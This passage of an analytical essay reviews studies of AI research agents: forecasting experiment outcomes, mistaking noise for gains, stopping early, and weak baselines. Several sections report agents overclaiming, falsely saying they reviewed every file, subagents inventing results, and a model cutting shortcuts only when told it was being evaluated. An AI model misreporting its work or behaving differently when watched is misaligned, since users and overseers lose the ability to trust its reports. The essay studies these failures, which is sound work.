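GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake by spending its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying one hypothesis after another, so it had little left when it began a larger test of its best candidate, and its experiments were again too small to support a conclusion. Its paper made no new contribution and had no appendices. However, the agent used a real dataset that had changed over time or between places, which the Opus agent had mostly avoided. It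 also registered its hypotheses and reported a negative result.

Unspent money can't be the whole explanation. One agent had more than half its credit left and the other had run out, yet both relied on weak experiments. Neither funded a test large enough to be informative.

Kirgis and colleagues count only five runs, and two of those were pilots with the model's reasoning switched off. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. Africa remarked in a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which is hardly a fair standard for independent work. A fault in OpenClaw also reset the alarm agent's session 14 times and the traits agent's five times, and each reset erased some of the agent's accumulated context.

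The assignment may have encouraged weak negative papers. Both agents had to submit something, so an agent whose ideas had all failed could only write up the failure. A human researcher could have told a supervisor that the project hadn't worked and asked for another week or another question.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, disclose that some members of the core team are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely to come soon, and they would like future teams to include "adversarial collaborators". The rejections seem reliable, since the agents' own reviewers had no rival method to defend and never accepted the papers either. The explanation of why the agents failed depends much more on how the researchers interpreted the logs.

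### One success in fifteen attempts

An agent can also hold on to a bad idea for too long. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) is a benchmark built from five award-winning conference papers published in 2025. It keeps each paper's data, baselines and scoring code but removes the new method. The agent has to invent its own method and beat the baselines on the paper's measures, using a single graphics processor for no more than 24 hours. The success criterion is therefore mostly fixed, unlike in CRUX, and the agent has to decide which ideas to spend time on.

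Garikaparthi and colleagues had an agent running GPT-5 try each of five tasks three times. It beat the baselines in one of the 15 runs and completed an average of only 26.5% of the sub-tasks. Its performance stopped improving after about nine hours. The researchers list overconfidence in weak hypotheses, impatience and poor time management among the recurring failures. Agents running Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, each in its maker's own scaffold, showed a similar gap between what they could do occasionally and what they did reliably.

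In the one success, the agent improved on the baselines by 11.5% and also beat the method that the benchmark had withheld. That method came from a paper on explaining predictions about time series, which was a Spotlight at ICML, another leading conference. In its other two attempts at the same task, the agent did not even beat the baselines.

A single failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a target is out of reach. If each run had an independent one in fifteen chance of success, the agent would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs (1 − (14/15)¹⁰ ≈ 0.50). The real chance surely differs between tasks, and one success in 15 is compatible with a rate from about 0.2% to 32%. Still, the agent could reasonably have pursued a target that ambitious, as long as it estimated its chance of success at about 7% per attempt and budgeted for several attempts.

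An agent that plans several attempts also has to decide in advance how it will judge the best one. The agent in ResearchGym could use the scoring program while it worked, so some of a winning run's margin could come from choosing whatever happened to score well. A final run on fresh data would show how much of the margin came from that choice.

### Do stronger models persist?

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. They could not use Fable 5 as a research agent in the original study because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They do not appear to have published results from the new runs yet, so the evidence on stronger models comes from other kinds of work.

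Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested public models on work relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. One task, designing new evaluations of AI systems, comes close to setting a success criterion. METR's staff did not consider any of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But on tasks that a program can check, the length of work that models can complete is still growing exponentially.

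The models are getting better at designing evaluations, though. METR rated Opus 5.5 and other new models "borderline above the bar" on this task, where models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". An evaluation can apparently meet METR's standard without its staff wanting to use it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. That fits the CRUX results, but neither Epoch's tasks nor METR's required an agent to pursue an ambitious aim for six days. It is therefore unclear whether the newest models would still abandon such an aim after a few hours.

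### Honest in one study, overclaiming in another

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' raw model calls and all their committed code, and found no significant reward hacking. The agents had started with more marketable claims but dropped them when the evidence went against them. In a review, Nguyen called the alarm paper's honesty "commendable". The agents' honesty surprised the collaborators, since seven of the eleven who responded had expected the agents to report results selectively.

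In AutoResearchEval, Fei and colleagues' AI judge flagged 78.1% of runs for overclaiming. The contrast with CRUX is large, even though that label also covers open exaggeration.

A difference in models can't explain this, because Opus 4.8 was one of the eight systems in AutoResearchEval, and the lowest overclaiming rate among the eight was 69%. Chance could explain a little of it. If an Opus 4.8 run had a 69% chance of being labeled as overclaiming, two independent runs would both avoid the label about 10% of the time.

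The difference in judging explains more. Kirgis and colleagues looked for agents that hid or misrepresented experiments or data to support a more compelling conclusion. An agent that openly reports a weak negative result doesn't meet that definition. Fei and colleagues' judge used broader labels. It would probably have marked the alarm paper for overclaiming, because the paper generalized from a few failed signals to all possible signals. Both CRUX papers also seem to fit the judge's label for agents that find a severe flaw in their work and deliver it anyway. Some of Kirgis's collaborators argued that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking.

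The instructions also differed. The main agent in CRUX was told to double-check what its subagents reported. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented results, and the main agent caught all five before the final draft. Some of the honesty in the final papers therefore came from how the researchers organised the work. AutoResearchEval had no comparable check before delivery.

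The tasks also rewarded different things. A CRUX agent faced repeated hostile reviews, and the human graders used the NeurIPS form, under which reviewers are supposed to reward candour about limitations. Adding another caveat was an easy way to answer criticism. AutoResearchEval agents had only a few hours to produce a finding, and some had a numerical target to reach, so a stronger claim could look like a better answer. Nobody has varied the review process while keeping the model and the question the same, so we can't tell how much each of these differences matters.

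Kirgis and colleagues also told their agents that they were being evaluated, which might have made them behave better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, in coding tests, adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These were quick experiments on a single environment. Because peralice describes Fable 5.2 as apparently the first model to respond this way, the warning is unlikely to explain why Opus 4.8 was honest, but it could distort a repeat of CRUX with the newest models.

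The same tests are a reason to check code as well as prose. At first peralice thought the automatic graders had wrongly accused Fable 5.2 of cheating, because the model's account of its solutions sounded honest. On closer reading, peralice found that the numbers in that account differed slightly from those in the code, and that the difference mattered. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code, which makes their finding more credible than one based on the papers alone. A direct comparison would take little work. Fei and colleagues' judge could label the CRUX logs, and the CRUX researchers could read a sample of the AutoResearchEval runs.

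## Can an agent judge whether it will meet, or has met, its criterion?

Before an experiment, an agent that sets its own success criterion has to estimate its chance of success, because a calibrated criterion requires that estimate. Afterwards it has to recognise whether it succeeded, or it won't know when to stop. Agents get both judgements wrong, and the two errors need different remedies. Knowing more about machine learning might help an agent predict whether sorted training text will beat shuffled text, but it wouldn't show whether a lead of 0.001 bits per byte was luck.

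### Predicting the result of an experiment

In 2025, language models were poor at predicting which of two research ideas would work better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested them on pairs of competing methods from conference papers, asking which method had won on more of the benchmarks. GPT-4.1 got about 52% of 1,585 pairs right, and OpenAI's o3 did little better. GPT-4.1 reached 77% after it was trained on 6,000 older pairs and given a tool for finding related papers. On 45 harder pairs, this system scored 64.4%, compared with 48.9% for the majority vote of five human experts.

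The untrained models' scores may understate their ability. Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, once in each order, and marked the answer wrong if the two replies disagreed. A model that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25%, not 50%.

To set a target, an agent needs to predict how large a gain will be, not just which of two ideas is better. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested five recent models on this. They had models propose 288 changes to working solutions for eight old machine learning competitions, half intended to improve the score and half to worsen it. Each tested model saw the code, its current score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. To put the competitions on a common scale, the researchers divided each score change by the standard deviation of the score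 changes in that competition.

| Model | Predicted the right direction | R² | Real change per extra unit predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.62 |

R² measures how closely the forecasts follow the results, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect straight line. The last column is calculated from the published figures. Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes. When a change improved the score by two units, for example, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2. But an agent setting a target has only the forecast and must estimate the result from it, and for that purpose the forecasts are too extreme.

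The slope of a straight line that predicts forecasts from results, multiplied by the slope of one that predicts results from forecasts, equals R². For Opus 5.5, R² is 0.49 and the first slope is 0.61, so the second is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.80. For every extra unit of improvement that Opus 5.5 predicts, the score improves by only about 0.8 units on average. An agent that used its raw forecasts as targets would tend to fall short, and it could correct for this by shrinking them.

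Records of earlier experiments improve a model's forecasts more than extra thinking does. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the gains from changes to how language models are trained or run. They scored it by rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts put the changes in the right order and 0 if the forecast order is unrelated to the right one. Records from the same project raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. In one project, the model scored 0.65 with maximum thinking and no records, and 0.89 with brief thinking and records. In another, just 34 records raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.62. An agent would therefore benefit from running some pilot experiments before it sets a target.

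No forecaster can predict the part of a result that comes from chance. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) estimated how much this limits forecasts by repeating 24 experiments nine times each. On their scale, predicting that the next score will equal the last one gives an error of 0.61, while a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21. The best models' error is about halfway between the two.

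### Predicting its own success

An agent's chance of success also depends on its own skill. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unresolved conjectures from geometric analysis, each of which it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It stated its odds for each and then spent up to three weeks on them. The researchers excluded 13 problems that were already solved or badly stated. The model expected to settle about 54 of the remaining 87 but settled nine.

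| Stated chance | Problems | Average forecast | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

A calibration curve plots the last two columns, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the actual success rate on the vertical. Accurate forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal, and points below it show overconfidence. All five points here are far below it, but across the first four, the success rate rises with the forecast. The success rates are uncertain because the groups are small. Three successes out of eight, for example, are compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 69%.

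The Brier score sums up such forecasts in one number:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²,

where p is the stated chance and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. The model scored 0.351. It would have scored 0.25 by saying 50% every time, and about 0.09 by saying 10%. Yet given one problem that it settled and one that it didn't, it had assigned the higher chance to the settled one about 71% of the time. The forecasts were useful for deciding what to try first and nearly useless as odds.

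The request may have inflated the forecasts, because a model that must list 100 problems, each with at least an even chance of success, has to exaggerate if it can't find that many. Khaitan and colleagues also describe a more ordinary mistake, in which the model reduced a conjecture to a simpler statement and treated that as nearly a proof. Work on the problem forecast at 90% ended this way, with the simpler statement still unproved.

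Overconfidence is just as common in programming. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found it in every model tested on short coding tasks, though it was shrinking in newer Claude models. One might expect an agent to judge better once the work is finished. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, checked this on 100 larger tasks by having a second agent, running the same model, estimate the chance of success before and after the first agent wrote its code:

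| Model | Average estimate after reading the finished code | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Reading the finished code didn't help the second agent tell successes from failures. If anything, it did slightly worse than before the work began, although the differences could be chance. In one case, it initially estimated a 45% chance of success because the task required a setting whose name it couldn't look up. After reading a plausible solution, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

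Telling the second agent to look for bugs made its estimates more accurate. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction only lowered all the estimates by about the same amount, and a simple statistical correction based on past results worked far better. For the other two models, the estimates fell more for solutions that failed, which suggests that the search found real problems, but the samples were too small to be sure. The second agent could read the code but not run it. A research agent has the results of its experiments, so its judgement ought to be better.

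### Recognising a real improvement

Having the results doesn't seem to be enough. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, analysed 119 existing run logs covering 12 tasks, using an automated method that flagged 10 of 11 runs already known to have cheated. For two kinds of work, they could compare what the agent concluded from each experiment with its logged result. One was a contest to train a small language model faster than the record, and the other was chip design. The table gives the share of experiments that really beat the best result so far in the run:

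| Agent's conclusion | Training speed (310 experiments) | Chip design (150 experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% |
| None stated | 3% | 31% |

On the speed task, a result that the agent called an improvement was far more likely to be one than a result it dismissed, but most of the claimed improvements were still false. In chip design, an experiment that the agent called an improvement was no more likely to be one than an experiment it did not comment on. Some of these errors may depend on how "improvement" is defined, because an agent could correctly say that a design beat the previous one even though it fell short of the run's best.

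The agents also built on the false gains. On the speed task, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments (60%) did so.

Shi and colleagues trace the false claims on the speed task to noise. Running the same configuration twice moved the score by more than most changes to the configuration did. Suppose, as in the sorted-text example, that repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.002 bits per byte, and that the true effects of an agent's changes are smaller, with a standard deviation of 0.001 around zero. If both follow a bell curve, and the agent compares one run with one run, then

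expected true gain = observed gain × 0.001² / (0.001² + 2 × 0.002²) = observed gain / 9.

An observed gain of 0.003 then means an expected true gain of about 0.0003, with a 36% chance that the change didn't improve the model. Noise is a less obvious explanation in chip design, where a hidden grader scored the agents' work and their own measurements may have differed from the grader's.

Even an agent that follows a fixed rule can mistake noise for improvement. In *PACE* (2026), agents that modify themselves kept any change that raised their score on development data. They kept 13 to 21 changes per run, but 72–100% of these were not real improvements when checked with the randomness switched off. With a statistical test instead, they kept fewer than one change per run. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a precaution that takes less compute. The system first measures the noise, then reruns any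 change that shows a small gain with a new random seed and accepts it only if both runs beat the current best score. If that best score was not itself lucky, a useless change would pass about a quarter of the time instead of half.

Good human researchers take such precautions unprompted. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured the spread between repeated runs in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that spread. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. Poor judgement of noise needn't ruin the final result, though. On the same tasks, Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's score with less than half the computing time. The tasks came with a fast, low-noise scoring program, which made this judgement much easier than in most research.

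When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring program on four of the tasks, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, although with so few tasks this could be chance. Both models built their own test sets in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its scores on that data often predicted its hidden test scores poorly. So an agent can read its own measurements correctly and still be wrong about whether it has succeeded.

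An agent that is poor at recognising success will also struggle to correct its forecasts, because it needs to know which of them came true. Suppose it gives each change a 60% chance of improving the score, later concludes that 60% of them did, and so considers itself perfectly calibrated. If only 16% of those claimed improvements were real, as on the speed task, then fewer than 10% of its changes were real improvements that it recognised. To correct its forecasts, it needs a more reliable measure of success than its own judgment.

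### Knowing when to stop

An agent that believes it has succeeded has little reason to go on. In the chip-design runs, the median agent stopped after 19% of the time it was allowed, and none used all of it. On every task, the best run stopped later than the worst. Stopping early may not have caused the worse results, though, because an agent that is making progress may be more inclined to continue.

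Extra time seems to help mainly when the agent uses it to try something new. Across the three benchmarks, Shi and colleagues found no relation between the number of steps in a run and how well it did. The number of new ideas the agent first tested in the second half of a run most clearly separated good runs from bad ones. In chip design, fourth and later attempts at the same idea made up 36% of experiments but produced 10% of the real gain.

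Agents may stop early more because they have submitted something than because they judge that they have succeeded. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) reports that on one set of long tasks, agents ended 65.6% of runs themselves, at a median of 32% of the budget. Recent improvement did not predict stopping once the analysis accounted for when the agent had last submitted work for grading. Without that adjustment, the agents that had improved most recently were the most likely to stop, which is the opposite of how agents would behave if they stopped when progress dried up.

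An agent may hand in its work even after a bad review. One of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied in CRUX declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Agents also make the opposite mistake. *Termination Lag* (2026) finds that coding agents often reach a correct solution early but keep working, which wastes money and can break the solution. A stopping rule that the agent sets in advance, such as the ten final runs in the sorted-text example, would prevent both mistakes.

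### Declaring success anyway

The failures in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* were much easier to spot than a small gain lost in noise. Trehan and Chopra had agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro plan four research projects, with Claude models writing the code. Three failed. In one, the agent had to rebuild an existing system as its baseline and accidentally set the reward to zero throughout training. The baseline performed 95% below its published level, but the agent went ahead with the comparison. In another, the new method and the baseline both got perfect scores because the test was too easy, so the experiment couldn't show which was better.

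A separate evaluation agent caught both of these problems, but in general the evaluating and writing agents reported success despite obvious failures. Trehan and Chopra found that these agents had relied on summaries written by the agent that ran the experiments instead of the raw logs. They recommend that evaluators work from the raw results. They saw the problem repeatedly but didn't count how often it happened, and the models they used are now more than a year old.

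The fourth project also failed to meet its original criterion. The agents had set out to show that a method for detecting attacks on chatbots would beat a simple baseline, but the method missed 85–98% of the attacks. The system openly changed the question to why the method fails, and a conference for AI-written papers accepted the resulting paper. But the first draft played down the study's limitations, and people had to correct it.

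An agent may also report work that it never did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested for this with OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent has to review a collection of files. The log shows which files the agent opened, so nobody has to guess what it believed. The researchers were lenient and counted a file as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Twelve models completed 1,140 runs, and in 67.9% of them the agent left at least one file unread. This is what those agents told the user:

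| Account of an incomplete review | Share |
|---|---|
| Claimed to have read everything | 52.8% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% |

The first two rows add up to 80.4% after rounding. This share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted they hadn't opened every file missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

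Requiring agents to delegate part of the work to subagents led them to open more files, but the reviews that remained incomplete were at least as misleading as before. More repetitions or a better sense of noise wouldn't make the reports less misleading either. The agent needs to compare its report with its own log before delivering it.

The exact rates may not carry over to research, because Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding after finding that simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. But false reports are also common in everyday work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate collection of claims that agents had retracted after a user objected, 69% overstated success.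 One agent said its change would ensure that a database's tables existed, but its code skipped every command that would have created them. The user found out by restarting the server and getting the same errors.

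## Which baseline should a result have to beat?

A research agent can measure carefully and report honestly but still claim progress that doesn't exist, if it compares its method with a poor baseline. In the sorted-text experiment, the agent could train its shuffled model with a badly chosen learning rate, which sets how large an adjustment the model makes at each step of training. The sorted model would then win because the shuffled one was poorly trained, even though every number in the report would be correct.

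A baseline can be weak because the researcher left out a simple method that would have done well, tuned the old method less carefully than the new one, or copied an old score that others have since improved. The researcher can also choose datasets that suit the new method, much as some agents choose easy datasets. A reader who sees only the final table of results usually can't detect these problems.

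### What fifty trials can do

Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's score varies with its settings along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The agent tries 50 settings of its new method and keeps the best, but runs the baseline once. The highest of 50 draws is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the new method looks about 2.25 points better. It scores higher 98% of the time, because the baseline wins only if its one score is the highest of all 51.

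More trials for the baseline shrink the false lead:

| Trials for the baseline | Average lead of the new method | Chance that it comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 points | 98% |
| 5 | 1.09 | 91% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 83% |
| 25 | 0.28 | 67% |
| 50 | 0 | 50% |

Requiring a two-point lead wouldn't solve the problem, because the new method would still achieve one about 59% of the time against a baseline with one trial.

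A held-out test set corrects for luck in picking the best setting, but not for comparing a tuned method with an untuned baseline. If the 50 scores differ purely by luck, the winning setting falls back to the average on fresh data and its lead disappears. If some settings really are better, the lead remains, however much fresh data the agent uses. That lead is a real gain from tuning, but tuning would have improved the baseline too, which the agent can find out only by tuning it.

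Researchers have proposed many replacements for AdamW, the standard optimizer (the rule that turns a language model's errors into changes to its weights), and they say these train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) traced part of the reported speedup to a poorly tuned baseline, a GPT-3 recipe that several papers had used for AdamW. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. The study then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately, adjusting one setting at a time until no change helped. None of the alternatives was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and for models with 1.2 billion parameters the speedup fell to about 1.1 times.

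Giving both methods identical settings isn't a fair test either. The rival optimizer Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1 (weight decay pulls the weights towards zero). *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine groups of settings to tune for a strong AdamW baseline, from the learning rate to numerical precision. It also warns that a new optimizer can lose unfairly if it is run with AdamW's settings.

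### Old results against stronger opponents

Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products based on what people chose before, provided an early warning. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2021) extended a reanalysis of the field published in 2019. They collected 26 conference papers from 2015 to 2018 that proposed neural networks for the task, and were able to run 12 of them. They kept each paper's datasets, measures and procedure, but added older methods, such as simply recommending what similar users liked, and gave each of these 50 tuning trials.

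Simple methods beat 11 of the 12 neural networks, and the twelfth was clearly better on only one dataset. The reanalysis was reasonably fair to the networks, since in all but one case it used the best settings from their original papers. Two of the strongest simple methods, based on random walks between users and items, had appeared at leading venues years earlier, but hardly anyone had used them as baselines.

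McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found the same problem in physics. They reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods do. Of 76 papers that claimed to be faster or otherwise better, 60 (79%) had a weak baseline. McGreivy and Hakim applied two rules:

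- **Equal accuracy or equal running time.** A standard solver can give up accuracy for speed by using a coarser grid. Many papers compared a rough but fast neural network with a slow, highly accurate solver. By that method, a solver could turn out to be orders of magnitude faster than itself.
- **An efficient opponent.** The standard solver has to be a good one for the equation in question. Some solvers are hundreds of times slower than others on the same problem.

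They also repeated ten of the comparisons with better solvers. In nine, the better solver was at least a hundred times faster than the one in the paper, and in seven it beat the neural network. They mainly chose well-known papers to repeat, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. The 79% may be too low, because when they were unsure about a paper's baseline, they didn't count it as weak. Papers with strong baselines tended to report smaller gains, as one would expect if weak baselines produced some of the large ones.

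The number of opponents matters as well as their quality. Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026), in *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, looked at 28 papers about methods for choosing the most useful columns of a dataset. They counted how often each paper's new method beat all its baselines:

| Period | Average number of baselines | Average number of datasets | Datasets on which the new method won |
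|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s and 2000s | 2.6 | 3.4 | 100% |
| 2020s | 7.7 | 11.0 | 68.5% |

This decline is partly because beating eight methods is harder than beating three, and partly because the field has matured. The more recent figure is still surprisingly high, since a new method that was only as good as eight old ones would come first on about 11% of datasets. Either the new methods really are much better, or their inventors had some freedom in choosing the comparison. Ebiele and colleagues point out that anyone with enough computing power can run many datasets and report the ones where the new method wins. Some of the papers described more datasets than they reported results for.

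### Low scores for familiar methods

The problem has continued despite these warnings. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers on learning from networks, such as citations between articles or bonds between atoms. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method scored significantly lower than it had on the same dataset in an earlier paper.

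That percentage exaggerates the problem. The average paper contributed about 31 results, and Ritzert did not correct for the number of comparisons. If each result had a 2.5% chance of falling significantly below a published score by luck, more than half the papers would have at least one such result. The best published score for a method is also partly luck, because it is the highest of many attempts. Some of the papers may also have tested the same method in slightly different ways.

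The size of the gaps is more worrying. Suppose a paper reports a score of 80 for an old method and the record is 90, but someone else had already scored 86 with the old method. The better score closes 60% of the distance to the record. In 38.5% of the cases that Ritzert examined, the better score closed at least half the distance. The problem was less common on a group of datasets with a public, maintained leaderboard, where researchers can easily look up the best scores.

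Ritzert also compared graph methods with a very simple baseline, a plain neural network that ignores the connections between items. In 57.3% of the papers that used Cornell, an old dataset, every graph method scored below the best known result for such a network. A paper could therefore report steady progress among graph methods on Cornell without showing that using the graph helped.

When a researcher trains an existing model further, the baseline is the same model before the extra training, and this baseline is easy to measure wrongly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven popular papers that used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to improve language models' reasoning. Most of the papers gave the starting model a score well below the one its developers or independent testers had reported. Some of the trained models did worse than the correctly measured starting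 model.

In the best-known case, random rewards appeared to raise a model's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems by 21.4 points. The paper reported a score of about 49% before training, but other researchers had measured about 64%. Chandak and colleagues suspect faults such as a wrong answer format or an unsuitable limit on the length of replies. If so, training might mostly teach the model to present its answers in the way the test requires, which a better prompt could achieve without any training.

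The missing 15 points don't prove that the gain was false. A commenter on the forum version of Chandak and colleagues' post objected that a better test set-up might add 15 points to the trained model as well. The researchers agreed that someone should test the original and trained models in the same way, but knew of no public copies of the trained ones. The commenter concluded that the papers had provided too little evidence, which seems right. An agent that trains a model has both versions, so it can avoid this dispute by testing them with the same prompts and limits.

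Methods being compared can receive unequal information as well as unequal tuning. In code evolution, a language model repeatedly rewrites and recombines programs to find one that scores well on a problem. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared one such system, ShinkaEvolve, with two much simpler procedures on nine mathematical problems. All three were given the same short prompt and a budget of $20 per problem. The first simple procedure, which asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best one, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second, which shows the model a random selection of its earlier working programs, did so on six.

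ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for one of these problems, packing circles into a square, contains expert hints. It found its best published result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them. A researcher who gave the hints only to the new system would wrongly credit its search procedure for the improvement they caused. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem in the main comparison because of the cost, so they can't rank the systems precisely. But they had to run the simple procedures to find that the extra machinery made no obvious difference.

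### An opponent built in half an hour

Building a good baseline can take researchers days of work on a method they don't care about, and this has long been an excuse for weak ones. A language model can now do much of that work. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 36 prediction tasks from studies published between January 2024 and September 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Each study had proposed a deep learning method (a neural network with many layers) for a problem in the physical or life sciences.

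For each task, Claude Opus 5 received the training data and the test inputs, but not the test answers. It wrote a single script that could run for up to 30 minutes, with no graphics processor, internet access or previously trained models. The researchers repeated this five times per task and compared the result with the published score:

simple baseline strength = (score of automatic baseline − score of trivial predictor) / (score of published method − score of trivial predictor).

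A trivial predictor might always give the most common answer. If it gets 50% of cases right, the published method 90% and the automatic baseline 88%, the baseline's strength is 38/40, or 95%. This figure depends on the choice of trivial predictor. With one that scored 80%, the same baseline would have a strength of only 8/10.

Over the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean 85.7%. On 12 tasks, the typical automatic baseline matched or beat the published method. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions. Counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but leaves the median unchanged.

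The prompt asked only for a reasonable model, so the baselines weren't all simple. Of the 157 scripts that worked, 85 used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and 47 used a neural network library. But they needed little compute, which makes them a useful test. If a script that runs for half an hour on an ordinary processor gets within 5% of the published gain, the new architecture can't be responsible for most of that gain.

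Six tasks came out below 50%, all with raw inputs such as genetic sequences or atomic coordinates rather than tables of measurements. Other tasks with similar inputs came out near 100%. More computing may help, since the mean strength on nine tasks rose from 0.88 for a single half-hour attempt to 0.96 for five hours of repeated improvement, but with so few tasks the difference could be chance.

Ellington and colleagues compared their baselines with the published scores and did not rerun the deep learning methods. The instructions available to the model also gave the published score for most tasks, so it often had a target to reach, and its training data may have included some of the datasets. These are reasons not to treat 12 of the 36 papers as refuted. The published methods may also be easier to interpret or lead to scientific insights, which a score doesn't measure.

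For an agent testing its own idea, the resources needed to build such a baseline matter most. The agent could have one ready before it started writing its new method. The risk is that it would build a weak one to make its method look better. A separate agent could build the baseline instead, with instructions to get the best score it can and no knowledge of the new method. Ellington and colleagues' results suggest that this second agent wouldn't be at much of a disadvantage. When they withheld the text of the paper on nine tasks, the median strength fell only from 0.88 to about 0.82. It fell to 0.62 when they withheld nine tenths of the training data.

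About one in eight attempts produced nothing, so one failed attempt shouldn't count as evidence that the problem is hard. The second agent should make several attempts and use validation data to choose among them. All 36 tasks were ordinary prediction problems with a fixed measure, and nobody has shown that the procedure works for questions like the sorted-text one, where the baseline is another way of training a language model.

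### Choosing the opponents

Agents need some rules for choosing baselines because the models behind them do it badly. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the background and method of 300 machine learning papers and asked them to design the experiments. No model averaged more than 2.3 out of 5 for its choice of baselines. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 2.3 for baselines but 4.6 for planning supplementary analyses, and web search made little difference. These models are about a year old. The marking was also somewhat circular, because a judge compared each choice with the baselines in the original paper, which may have been badly chosen themselves.

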